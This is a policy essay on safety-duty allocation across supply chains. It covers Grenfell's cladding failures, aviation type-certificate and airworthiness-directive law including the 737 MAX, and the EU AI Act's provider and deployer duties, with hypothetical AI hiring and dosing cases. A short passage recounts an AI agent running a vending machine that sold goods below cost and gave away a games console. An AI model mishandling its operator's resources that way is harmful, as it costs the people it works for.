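On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. Builders had finished refurbishing the tower the year before. *The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower* (Grenfell Tower Inquiry, 2024) concluded that the new cladding panels, which had a polyethylene core, were the main reason the fire spread so quickly.

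The client was the tenant management organisation (TMO) that managed the flats. The architect, Studio E, had never put new cladding on a residential tower. A resident, Edward Daffarn, asked about the firm's experience at a 2012 meeting, but the TMO apparently never answered him. The principal contractor, Rydon, was responsible to the TMO under its contract for the whole design, including work Studio E had already done, though Rydon's contracts manager seemed not to realise this. Rydon hired a specialist firm, Harley, for the cladding.

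The Inquiry described a "merry-go-round of buck-passing" over who should check that Harley's drawings met the fire rules. Ray Bailey and Ben Bailey of Harley thought that their design manager, Daniel Anketell-Jones, was checking them. Anketell-Jones told the Inquiry that this was the architect's job, although the Inquiry doubted that he had believed this at the time. Studio E thought it only had to check that the drawings matched the intended appearance. Kevin Lamb, who produced the drawings for Harley without a formal contract, assumed that others had settled the choice of materials before he joined. Several of the firms also relied on the council's building control officers to catch mistakes.

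These firms did have duties. The Inquiry found that Studio E had misunderstood its contract and that Harley should have checked its own designs regardless of what Studio E did. It concluded that Rydon should have established who was responsible for each decision in the project. Rydon had overall responsibility by contract, but it too assumed that others were doing the checking, so making one firm responsible for everything would not have solved the problem by itself.

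When deliveries of one insulation product were delayed in 2015, Harley also ordered and installed another without telling Rydon. Harley had used the substitute on other buildings, and the certificate it consulted was seven years old. Choosing the substitute was a design decision in CDM terms, but nobody treated it as one.

### A duty holder by default

The TMO had to appoint a principal designer by October 2015, when the refurbishment was well under way. The consultancy Artelia, which had been the CDM co-ordinator, refused the role. Claire Williams, the TMO's project manager, asked other firms on the project, including Rydon, but they all declined. The TMO then took the role itself, after being advised that the design was "fundamentally complete". Artelia's Neil Reed warned Williams that the TMO would need someone to check the health and safety file and offered to supply an adviser, but the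 TMO refused.

The TMO asked Rydon to complete the file, and Rydon passed the job to another company, which produced a three-page list of cross-references to the building manual. The Inquiry described the finished file as "incomplete, confusing and thoroughly unhelpful", but expressed no view on whether a better file would have helped firefighters on the night.

The default rule ensures that someone holds the duty, but not that the duty holder is competent. A firm without the right skills must refuse an appointment as principal designer, but a client that appoints nobody takes on the duties even if, as in this case, it is the party least able to perform them.

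The fire is weaker evidence about the wording of CDM 2015. Much of the design work was done under the 2007 version, and the rules on fire spreading over outside walls are in separate building regulations. Regulation 9 protects users of a finished structure only if it is a workplace, so it would not have covered residents in their flats.

### Accountable persons

Parliament responded to the fire with the Building Safety Act 2022. Every occupied residential building in England that is at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall must now have an accountable person. This is the person or company that owns the common parts, such as the stairs and outer walls, or has a legal duty to repair them. If there are several, the one responsible for the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person, who must register the building and is named on the public register.

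Accountable persons must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, and take all reasonable steps to prevent them. The principal accountable person must also write a safety case report showing how they are managing these risks. These duties are close to those of a chemical operator under Seveso law. They go much further than the client's duty to keep a file, because someone must keep managing the building's risks after the builders have left.

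The Act also led to a separate principal designer role for compliance with building regulations. According to the law firm Beale & Co, the Inquiry wants a senior manager at the principal designer's firm to sign a statement before work on a high-risk building is approved. The statement would confirm that the firm has taken all reasonable steps to ensure that the building as designed will be safe.

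### A bank orders an AI system

In a hypothetical case, a British bank wants an AI system to read small businesses' loan applications and recommend which to accept. It hires an integrator in Bristol, which builds the system on an American developer's hosted model. Another firm connects the system to the bank's records.

Under a scheme like CDM 2015, the bank would be the client. The integrator would be the principal designer, because it chooses the model and decides what the system may do. It would also be the principal contractor, because it builds the system and coordinates the work. The firm connecting the records would be a contractor. The developer would have no role, since its model is a standard product like the boiler. If the developer fine-tuned a version for the bank, it would become a designer.

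The bank could perform much of the client's duty well. It could allow three months for testing instead of demanding a launch in six weeks. It could also tell the integrator about known problems in the bank's records, such as that some branches used to list refused applications as withdrawn. If it hired several firms and put none of them in charge of safety, it would have to coordinate them itself.

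The integrator would have to remove risks before relying on warnings. For example, it could build a system that can recommend a loan but never reject one, rather than telling staff to watch for unfair refusals. Lawmakers would need to extend the designer's duty to loan applicants, though, because applicants, like Grenfell's residents, use what was designed but not as a workplace.

The bank can judge a lending decision but, like most deployers, knows little about the model, and the integrator may know little more. An unaltered version of regulation 10 would not help much, because neither firm commissioned the model, which already existed. Lawmakers could extend the rule to models that a firm selects, but the integrator would then have to vouch for design work it cannot inspect, whereas a British contractor can have an engineer check the calculations for Polish steelwork. The integrator can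 still test the model from outside and reject it if the results are poor.

The bank's weak bargaining power over the developer is a bigger problem. A building client can influence firms it never meets, because it pays the principal contractor, which pays the others. The bank can dictate terms to the integrator, but it is only one of the developer's thousands of customers, probably on a standard contract. HSE's reasons for making the client accountable therefore apply to the integrator's work but mostly not to the developer's.

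A building also stays much the same until someone orders more work, while a developer can replace a hosted model overnight. That would be a design change with no client, and it could make the system's safety file inaccurate without anyone at the bank knowing. The integrator could ask for time to test the new version before the old one is withdrawn, but the developer might refuse. The scheme would work better if developers had their own duty to announce changes in advance.

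The bank would be the natural accountable person for a system already in use, because it decides whether to keep using the system and has staff who can read a test report. A dental practice that buys an AI receptionist can also switch it off, but it probably has nobody who can judge whether it is safe. Lawmakers could treat customers like this the way CDM 2015 treats homeowners, and pass the client's duties to the integrator.

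## How does aviation keep a designer responsible after an aircraft is sold?

Aviation law makes the company that designed an aircraft responsible for the design for as long as the aircraft flies. Under CDM 2015, by contrast, an architect's duties mostly end when the builders leave, and nobody has to tell the architect about a crack that appears ten years later. The aircraft's owner or operator (whoever runs the flights, usually an airline) has a separate duty to keep that particular aircraft fit to fly.

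### The designer's duty and the airline's duty

A new type of airliner needs a type certificate, which is a regulator's approval of its design. In the EU, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues the certificate under Part 21, an annex to Regulation 748/2012. The current text (EUR-Lex, 2025) normally requires the designer to be approved as a competent design organisation. The designer must also flight-test the aircraft for at least 150 hours and declare that it has found nothing that could make the aircraft unsafe for its intended use.

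A type certificate has no expiry date, but it stays valid only while the holder keeps meeting its obligations. For example, the holder of a certificate for a large aeroplane must keep its structural monitoring programme up to date throughout the aeroplane's working life, taking account of what happens in service. The holder can transfer the certificate only to someone able to take over these duties. A similar rule would close the gap that California's and New York's AI laws leave when a large developer sells a model.

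EASA's *Annex I (Part-M)* to Regulation 1321/2014 requires an aircraft's owner to ensure that no flight takes place unless the aircraft is airworthy and its maintenance follows an approved programme. These duties pass to a lessee if the registration document names the lessee or the lease provides for it. A licensed airline is responsible for every aircraft it operates, whoever owns it. These rules leave less room for dispute over who is responsible, as happened after Buncefield.

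American law divides the duties in much the same way. In the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, *§ 91.403 General* makes the owner or operator "primarily responsible" for keeping an aircraft airworthy, and *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* sets out the designer's reporting duty.

| Duty | EU | US (Title 14 of the federal regulations) |
|---|---|---|
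| Designer reports dangerous defects | 21.A.3A: within 72 hours of identifying a possible unsafe condition | 21.3: within 24 hours of determining that a listed failure has occurred |
| Owner or operator keeps the aircraft airworthy | M.A.201 | 91.403 |
| Owner or operator carries out safety directives | M.A.303 | 39.7 |
| Outside firm gets approval for a major design change | 21.A.115 | 21.113 |

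### From one cracked bracket to the whole fleet

If a mechanic in Lisbon found a crack in a bracket that holds an engine to the wing, the European rules would work as follows.

1. The airline reports the crack to its national aviation authority and to the certificate holder, within 72 hours at the latest. If the mechanic works for an outside maintenance firm, that firm must also tell the airline.
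2. The certificate holder investigates. It must already have a system for collecting such reports from all airlines and looking for trends. EASA expects its first findings within 30 days of being notified, and normally a full analysis within three months.
3. EASA decides whether the problem is wider. If the crack makes the aircraft unsafe and other aircraft are likely to develop it too, EASA must issue an airworthiness directive, which is a binding safety order.
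4. The certificate holder proposes an inspection or a repair. Once EASA approves it, the holder makes instructions available to every owner and operator it knows of.
5. Every airline with an affected aircraft does the work by the directive's deadline. An aircraft that misses the deadline may not fly until the work is done, and the airline must keep a record of the directives each aircraft has complied with.

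The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually publishes a proposed directive for public comment before issuing it. In an emergency, according to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, it sends the directive straight to registered owners and operators, and the directive takes effect on receipt. Under eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, an operator that ignores a directive commits a new violation on every flight. An owner who has modified the affected part must still comply. If the modification makes the required repair impossible, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another way to address the danger.

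The regulator's approval of a design does not excuse the certificate holder from acting if the aircraft later proves unsafe. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that an aircraft can be unsafe even though it meets every applicable requirement, because experience in service may disprove assumptions that everyone accepted at certification.

The same guidance discusses how long airlines may fly with a known fault. EASA's target for large aeroplanes is no more than one catastrophe from technical causes in ten million flights or flying hours. If a fault made the risk ten times higher for a tenth of an aircraft's life, its average lifetime risk would nearly double (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9). The guidance suggests that an increase of about a third would be more acceptable. A tenfold risk would use up that allowance in 3.7% of the aircraft's life, or about 13 months out of 30 years, and the aircraft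 may have other faults in that time. EASA also considers what the public would lose if it grounded the aircraft.

### Modifications by other firms

Airlines often buy modifications from companies that did not design the aircraft. A specialist firm might convert old passenger jets into freighters. The firm needs a supplemental type certificate for a major change like this, which makes it responsible for its own modification.

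The firm must show that the change and every area of the aircraft it affects meet the safety requirements. According to EASA, the firm then has the same duties as the original designer to collect reports, investigate defects and propose corrections, but for its own change. The approval covers only the aircraft configurations that the firm has examined. If a later version of the jet has a different floor, the firm cannot assume that its freighter conversion is approved for that version.

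A firm that wants to modify an aircraft can produce all the technical evidence itself or arrange to use the original designer's data. If it uses the designer's data, the designer must confirm that it has no technical objection and agree to help keep the modified aircraft safe. This arrangement gives the firm knowledge it could not easily get by inspecting the aircraft, but the designer can refuse to enter into it.

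Under eCFR's *Subpart E—Supplemental Type Certificates*, an American supplemental certificate consists of the approval of the change together with the original type certificate, so the original design remains part of what the regulator has approved. European and American rules both require a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again. EASA does not require a firm that makes only minor changes to run a system for collecting defect reports.

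### Orphan aircraft

An aircraft becomes an orphan when nobody holds a valid type certificate for it. EASA explains that this happens if the certificate holder ceases to exist, stops meeting its obligations or gives up the certificate. Even if the aircraft is in perfect condition, nobody then has a duty to collect reports about its design and correct any faults.

EASA used to let many orphans keep flying under restricted certificates, based on airworthiness specifications for the particular design (EASA, *Specific Airworthiness Specifications*). Aircraft orphaned before 24 July 2018 can continue on this basis if EASA had issued such a specification. Some can also move to a simpler permit to fly. EASA's *How to move an orphan aircraft from Restricted Certificate of Airworthiness (RCoA)* justifies this with safety records from France, where similar orphans already fly under both arrangements.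 But EASA will not allow aircraft orphaned in future to operate, so owners have a strong reason to find a competent company to take over a design's certificate before the holder closes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and software called MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

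The airlines could not have corrected this design. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and explained it to airlines only after the first crash. Even an airline that knew about MCAS could not legally have rewritten it, because airlines may modify an aircraft only with approved design data.

Lion Air made mistakes. Its mechanics fitted a replacement sensor that a Florida repair shop had calibrated wrongly, and the airline flew the aircraft again after the same problem had appeared on the previous flight. Better maintenance might have saved that aircraft, but a single faulty sensor could still have brought down another aircraft.

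Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for pilots whose aircraft kept pushing its nose down, while Boeing worked on new software. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the FAA still let the aircraft fly. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using, as the instructions required, but they were flying too fast to turn the backup wheel by hand. They later switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

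China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and Europe and the United States followed within two days. The American grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA issued a directive requiring new software that compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time they indicate a problem, and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA also required new pilot training.

Boeing was clearly identified as the duty holder throughout, but the FAA relied on Boeing's employees for much of the certification work. In 2021 Boeing admitted to US prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more control over company employees who do certification work on its behalf. In 2024 the FAA adopted a rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to have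 a formal system for finding and managing hazards.

Part 21 lets EASA inspect a certificate holder's documents, facilities and tests, and requires the holder to arrange the same access to its suppliers. An AI regulator would need similar powers, and enough experts to use them, so that it did not have to rely only on what developers chose to tell it.

### Applying the scheme to AI

Under a similar scheme for AI, the developer would be the certificate holder, the fine-tuner would hold a supplemental certificate, and the deployer would be the operator. If a pharmacist at the Manchester hospital noticed that the Leeds firm's dosing system suggested an adult dose when a child's weight was missing, the hospital would have to report it to the regulator, the Leeds firm and the developer.

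The Leeds firm would investigate its fine-tuning, and the developer would investigate the original model's tendency to invent missing numbers. The regulator could meanwhile order every hospital using the system to block any dose calculated without a weight. If the developer's model were at fault, the order could also cover other products built on that model. A firm that had fine-tuned the model would have to comply or show that its own changes had removed the danger, as with a modified aircraft.

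This would address a weakness in the construction and transport schemes, where most information passes from the designer or sender to the user. A hospital that finds a fault in an AI model may have no contract with the developer, and other hospitals may never hear about the fault. Aviation law requires users to send information back to the designer, who can then correct the fault for everyone.

Dividing responsibility between the developer and the fine-tuner would be harder. An engineer can usually trace which parts of an aircraft a new cargo door affects, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the new data. To cover every affected area, the Leeds firm might have to retest the whole model, much like an applicant for a new type certificate, and it probably could not afford to. Small fine-tuners would need the developer's test results and cooperation, so lawmakers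 might have to require the developer to provide them rather than rely on private agreements. The EU has its own test for when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as unsafe. Aviation has a numerical target and detailed technical requirements, but no comparable standard exists for a general-purpose model that writes poems for one customer and suggests drug doses for another. Standards for particular uses would be easier to set. A regulator could, for example, set a maximum rate of dangerous dosing errors without deciding whether the underlying model is safe in general.

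Many deployers know much less about AI than airlines know about aircraft, but some aircraft owners are inexperienced too. Part-M allows the owner of a small private aircraft to contract an approved organisation to manage its airworthiness. A dental practice with an AI receptionist could likewise pay its supplier or another specialist to track safety orders and install corrections. The practice would still have to stop using the system if nobody was doing this work.

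A model would become an orphan if its developer closed or stopped supporting it. A rule like EASA's current one would then require the hospital to stop using the dosing system unless another company took over the developer's duties. This seems reasonable for drug doses but excessive for a museum that uses an old model to sort photographs, so lawmakers could limit the rule to uses in which a fault might seriously hurt someone. A good safety record could justify an exception, as it did for the French aircraft, but only for the use in which the model had that record.

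### A register, a binding recall and the power to ground

Aviation's system for correcting defects works because regulators can find the aircraft. Each one has a registration number and a registered owner known to the authorities. A directive is a binding recall, so the owner must carry out the correction or stop flying. If no correction is ready, regulators can ground every aircraft of that type, as they did with the 737 MAX. An owner who flies anyway has to use airports and controlled airspace, where somebody is likely to notice.

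| Requirement | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| A register of users | The host's customer accounts can provide one | The developer has no complete list, and users can pass copies on |
| Defect reports | The host can monitor use and must be contactable by its customers | The developer depends on users who choose to report |
| A binding recall | The host can install a correction for all its customers | The developer can only offer a correction |
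| The power to ground | The regulator can order the host to switch the model off | The regulator would have to find every copy |

Lawmakers could set up all of this for hosted models. A host could correct a model faster than airlines can repair a fleet, because mechanics have to reach each aircraft. But a bad correction would also reach every customer at once. In aviation, the regulator must approve the certificate holder's instructions before they go out, and a host could also test a correction with a few customers first. For an urgent fault, the regulator might let the host disable the dangerous function immediately, then approve the full correction later.

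A host's customer accounts are less complete than aviation's register. They show the software company that buys access to the model, but not necessarily the clinics that use that company's product, so the company would have to keep its own list of clinics and pass safety orders on to them. When several hosts offer the same model, the regulator would have to send the order to all of them. The regulator would also have to consider the effects of switching a model off. Airlines can book passengers on other aircraft, and a hospital would similarly need another way to calculate doses before the shutdown.

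The scheme cannot work in the same way for downloaded copies, which the developer cannot recall. A law could still require hospitals, banks and other professional users to register the models they run for high-risk purposes. A regulator could then send a safety order to the Manchester hospital even if the hospital ran the model on its own computers. But the register would depend on users coming forward, and a person who wanted to use a model for fraud would not register it. An unregistered model would also be harder to detect than an unregistered private aircraft, because it can run indefinitely on a home computer, while an aircraft has to leave its hangar to be useful.

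## How does the EU AI Act divide duties between providers and deployers?

The EU AI Act already divides duties between the firms in an AI supply chain. Its method comes mainly from EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a product meets the rules before selling it. The Act's equivalent of the manufacturer is the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The other main role is the deployer, such as a hospital or an employer.

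Lawmakers first wrote the Act around finished AI systems. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) explains that large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, emerged during the negotiations, so lawmakers added separate duties for the companies that provide them. The Act therefore has one set of duties for general-purpose models, whatever people use them for, and another for systems with high-risk uses.

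### General-purpose models

The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or audio, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Its provider then has four main duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request
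- give firms that plan to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Many open-source models are exempt from the first two. None of the four requires the model itself to be safe.

*Article 55* adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce risks that could affect the whole EU. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists a fourth duty, to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

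A voluntary code of practice, described in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), explains how providers can assess and limit a model's risks. Under the code, a provider must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Independent evaluators take part in the assessment, and the provider must restrict or hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable. This part of the Act is the closest to the Seveso duty to take all necessary measures, though the provider has a lot of discretion in deciding which risks are acceptable.

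### High-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, including education and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software for sorting job applicants' CVs as an employment example.

The Act places most duties on the system's provider. Article 16, reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the provider to ensure that the system meets the Act's technical requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must assess the system against these requirements before selling it and keep monitoring it afterwards.

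The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and watch for problems. A deployer that puts its own name on the system or changes it substantially can become its provider under Article 25(1).

### What applies now, and what has been delayed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026) amended the Act to postpone the high-risk duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products. It left the duties on model providers in force.

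| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

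One reason for the delay was that providers still lacked the technical standards that would show them how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The delay could exempt some systems permanently. Mayer Brown notes that the high-risk duties will cover a system in service before these dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An integrator that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged might therefore never have to meet the requirements for it.

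For now, the Commission can act against a model's provider, but nobody can enforce Article 26 against an employer that uses the model badly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### A hiring tool from end to end

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, when the high-risk duties for hiring apply, a supermarket chain in Madrid receives 60,000 job applications a year. An integrator in Rotterdam sells the chain a tool that reads the applications and ranks the candidates for each vacancy. The integrator built the tool on a hosted general-purpose model owned by a third company, the developer.

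The integrator is the provider of the tool, the supermarket is its deployer, and the developer is the provider of the model. The integrator first has to decide whether the tool is high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026, more than three months late (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Mayer Brown summarises the guidelines' recruitment examples. A program that looks for discriminatory wording in job adverts is not high-risk, but one that decides which qualifications a job requires is. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision, as they are at the supermarket.

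The integrator then has to get the tool ready for sale. It reads the developer's documentation and tests the tool, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ in only one respect. It also writes instructions and builds in logging and a way for recruiters to overrule a ranking. The Act lets the provider of a hiring tool assess compliance itself, without an outside inspection before the tool goes on sale.

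Before switching the tool on, the supermarket must choose recruiters with the training and authority to question the tool's rankings. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about them. If employees can also use the tool to apply for promotion, the supermarket must inform them and their representatives first. If the supermarket controls the tool's input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative.

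Some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. A city council would have to do this for the same hiring tool, but the supermarket would not. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission invites comments on a draft questionnaire for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

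| Task | Developer | Integrator | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Test for systemic risks, if it is a systemic-risk model | Manage the tool's risks and check that it complies | Carry out a data protection assessment where the law requires one |
| Document | Keep a technical file for regulators and information for integrators | Keep a technical file and write the instructions | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
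| Supervise | No specific duty | Design the tool so that people can oversee it | Assign trained staff with the authority to intervene |
| Monitor | Track serious incidents, if it is a systemic-risk model | Collect and study information on how the tool performs | Watch the tool in use and suspend it if it seems to create a risk |
| Report | Tell the AI Office about serious incidents, if it is a systemic-risk model | Tell the national authority about serious incidents | Tell the integrator about serious incidents first, then the authority |

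Six months later, a recruiter notices that well-qualified people who spent years caring for children are near the bottom of the rankings. The supermarket now has reason to think the tool puts applicants' rights at risk, even when recruiters follow the instructions. It must stop using the tool and inform the integrator and the Spanish authority without undue delay. The integrator must then investigate and correct the fault.

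Oversight only works if somebody looks at the candidates the tool ranks lowest. A recruiter who sees only the best 20 candidates out of 3,000 could supervise the tool conscientiously for years without noticing the problem. The supermarket's oversight therefore depends on whether the integrator designed the tool to show who it was rejecting. The Act is right to give both of them a duty, since neither could supervise the tool properly alone.

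Of the three, the integrator is the closest to a Seveso operator, because it has to show that the whole tool complies. But it may also be the smallest, and it depends on another company's model, which it cannot inspect.

### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) is meant to help with this dependence. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI model, tool, service, component or process for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

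Article 25(4)'s duty on suppliers covers a standard model even if its developer does not know of the supermarket. Seveso law puts no such duty on suppliers, which was a weakness at Buncefield, and CDM 2015 normally gives the maker of a standard product no role.

The Act leaves the details to the two companies. In Rotterdam, a useful agreement would let the integrator test a new version of the model before the developer withdraws the old one. It would also require the developer to disclose any bias it knows of in how the model judges people, and to name someone who will answer reports of faults.

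The Act exempts third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. If the integrator uses a free program to extract text from PDF files, the volunteers who wrote it don't have to sign an agreement with the integrator. This is sensible, because volunteers might stop publishing their work if they had to negotiate with every business that used it. The integrator must then find any faults in the program on its own. It might discover, for instance, that the program drops accented letters and garbles some applicants' names.

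The exception does not cover general-purpose models, so a developer that gives its model away is still supposed to make an agreement. This is odd, because Article 53 exempts many of the same developers from preparing documentation for integrators.

*Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that a provider may also be unable to identify every upstream supplier, let alone sign a contract with each. CERRE proposes that information should pass through firms' existing contracts. Suppliers could publish some of it, share some in confidence, and give the most sensitive material only to regulators.

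This would be practical, but firms in a chain of contracts could fail to pass on a warning, as the firms shipping the MSC Flaminia's cargo did. The contracts should therefore probably require each firm to pass on safety information unchanged.

The Commission said in December 2025 that the AI Office would produce guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The Commission's list of planned guidelines, reproduced in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, also covers the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems. In June, CERRE described the AI Office as still developing its guidelines. The value-chain guidelines had apparently not appeared by early December 2026, a year before the hiring rules start.

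### Faults in models without systemic risk

Suppose the integrator traces the fault to the model, which tends to treat any gap in a CV as a sign of unreliability. A recruitment agency in Warsaw that uses a different tool built on the same model probably has the same problem.

If the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the news may not reach Warsaw under the Act. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of such models have no duty to monitor them after release or to report serious incidents. The Act also does not require these providers and the firms that build on their models to tell each other about serious incidents. The integrator would have to report a serious incident to the Spanish authority, but it would not have to tell the developer, and the developer would not have to tell its other customers. Aviation law, by contrast, requires airlines to report dangerous defects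 to the designer.

Meyers and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have left this out to limit the burden on companies and to give responsibility to those with better access to information. The second reason is fairly persuasive for the first report of a problem, because the supermarket and the integrator see how the model is used and the developer does not. It is much less persuasive for what should happen next, because only the developer knows who else uses the model, and only it can correct the model for everyone.

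The gap may be smaller in practice. The integrator wants a corrected model, so it will probably complain to the developer anyway, and the Article 25(4) agreement could require both of them to share reports. Article 53 also requires the developer to keep its documentation up to date, so a developer that learns about the bias arguably has to document it. However, the integrator in Warsaw would benefit only if it reread the documentation. These remedies depend on good contracts or attentive customers, so a duty to pass on reports would be more reliable.

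The threshold makes the gap harder to justify, because the model's bias would do the same harm in Warsaw whether its training took 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP. Meyers and colleagues think training computation may become a poor measure of risk as developers get better at making small, specialised models. In that case, more products would depend on models whose providers have no reporting duties.

The paper recommends that every firm in the chain be required to share what others need to resolve an incident, and that companies set up a common system for reporting incidents, with safeguards for trade secrets. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project, though they bear no responsibility for its contents. The recommendations call for some caution because both companies might prefer the paper's broad principles of cooperation to fixed duties for cloud platforms, but anyone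 can confirm the gap in the Act by reading it.

### Knowledge and bargaining power

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act reduces the imbalance between firms but still leaves model providers with more expertise and money than the firms that depend on them. American experience suggests that software companies sometimes make their users responsible for managing risks, though users may have little practical control over those risks.

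Article 25(4) gives the integrator in Rotterdam a legal reason to ask for help, which a small customer would not otherwise have. But the article does not cover disagreements between the two companies about how much help is necessary. The developer could offer all its customers the same short agreement, and the integrator would have to accept it, find another model or give up the product. The article has no fallback like the default rule for clients in CDM 2015.

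The AI Office may publish model contract terms, and CERRE hopes these will become common practice. The terms will be voluntary, so a developer with thousands of customers could ignore them. They would still help a small integrator see what to ask for, and a regulator could compare a developer's standard agreement with them.

There is also a case against asking too much of suppliers. Meyers and colleagues worry that unclear responsibilities could discourage firms from supplying important inputs for high-risk systems. For example, a developer might forbid customers to use its model for hiring. This seems a real risk for small suppliers of data or software, but less so for a large developer, which would also be turning away customers in education, banking and healthcare.

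Some risks are also easier to deal with at the source. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that repeats sensitive information from its training data. The developer can fix this once, more reliably than hundreds of integrators could with separate filters. The Act would do better to require developers of all widely used models to fix such faults than to rely on those developers to describe them.

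### AI agents

The supermarket might later replace its ranking tool with an AI agent that searches for candidates, writes to them, answers their questions and arranges interviews. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act suits such agents. The Act assumes that an AI system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each firm has a distinct role, but an agent can use tools that its provider never tested.

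In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better models and oversight, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Two vending machines provide limited evidence, and models have improved a great deal since then. Still, the newspaper trial illustrates why a developer's own tests may not reveal how an agent will behave at a customer's premises.

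The accuracy requirement is hard to apply to agents. An integrator can measure how often a ranking tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but there is no single correct way to talk with an applicant. Human oversight is also harder, because a recruiter can check a list of names but not every message an agent sends to 3,000 people.

Some of the rules take account of agents. The code of practice requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them as part of agents that use tools and work towards a goal over time. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems also make it difficult for the provider of a general-purpose agent to disclaim responsibility. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that such an agent counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all of its materials, and that a disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible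 and foreseeable. In July 2026 the Commission also adopted guidelines that, according to Mayer Brown, require an agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The supermarket's applicants would therefore know whom to complain to.

The division between provider and deployer is easier to apply to an agent than the accuracy requirement is. The integrator still decides which tools the agent can use, and the supermarket still decides whether it may reject applicants without a recruiter's approval. But more now depends on the supermarket's choices, while Article 26 mostly requires a deployer to follow instructions that the integrator wrote before the agent assessed any applicants.

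## When does changing a model make the modifier responsible for it?

In the Madrid example, the integrator is the provider of the hiring tool and the supermarket is its deployer, but the supermarket can become the provider if it alters the tool. A similar question arises earlier in the supply chain when a firm fine-tunes a developer's general-purpose model. The EU test for a high-risk system depends on how the change affects the system or its purpose, while the test for a general-purpose model depends mostly on how much computation the change took.

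### Changing a high-risk system

Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently
- makes a substantial modification to a system that is already high-risk and remains so
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

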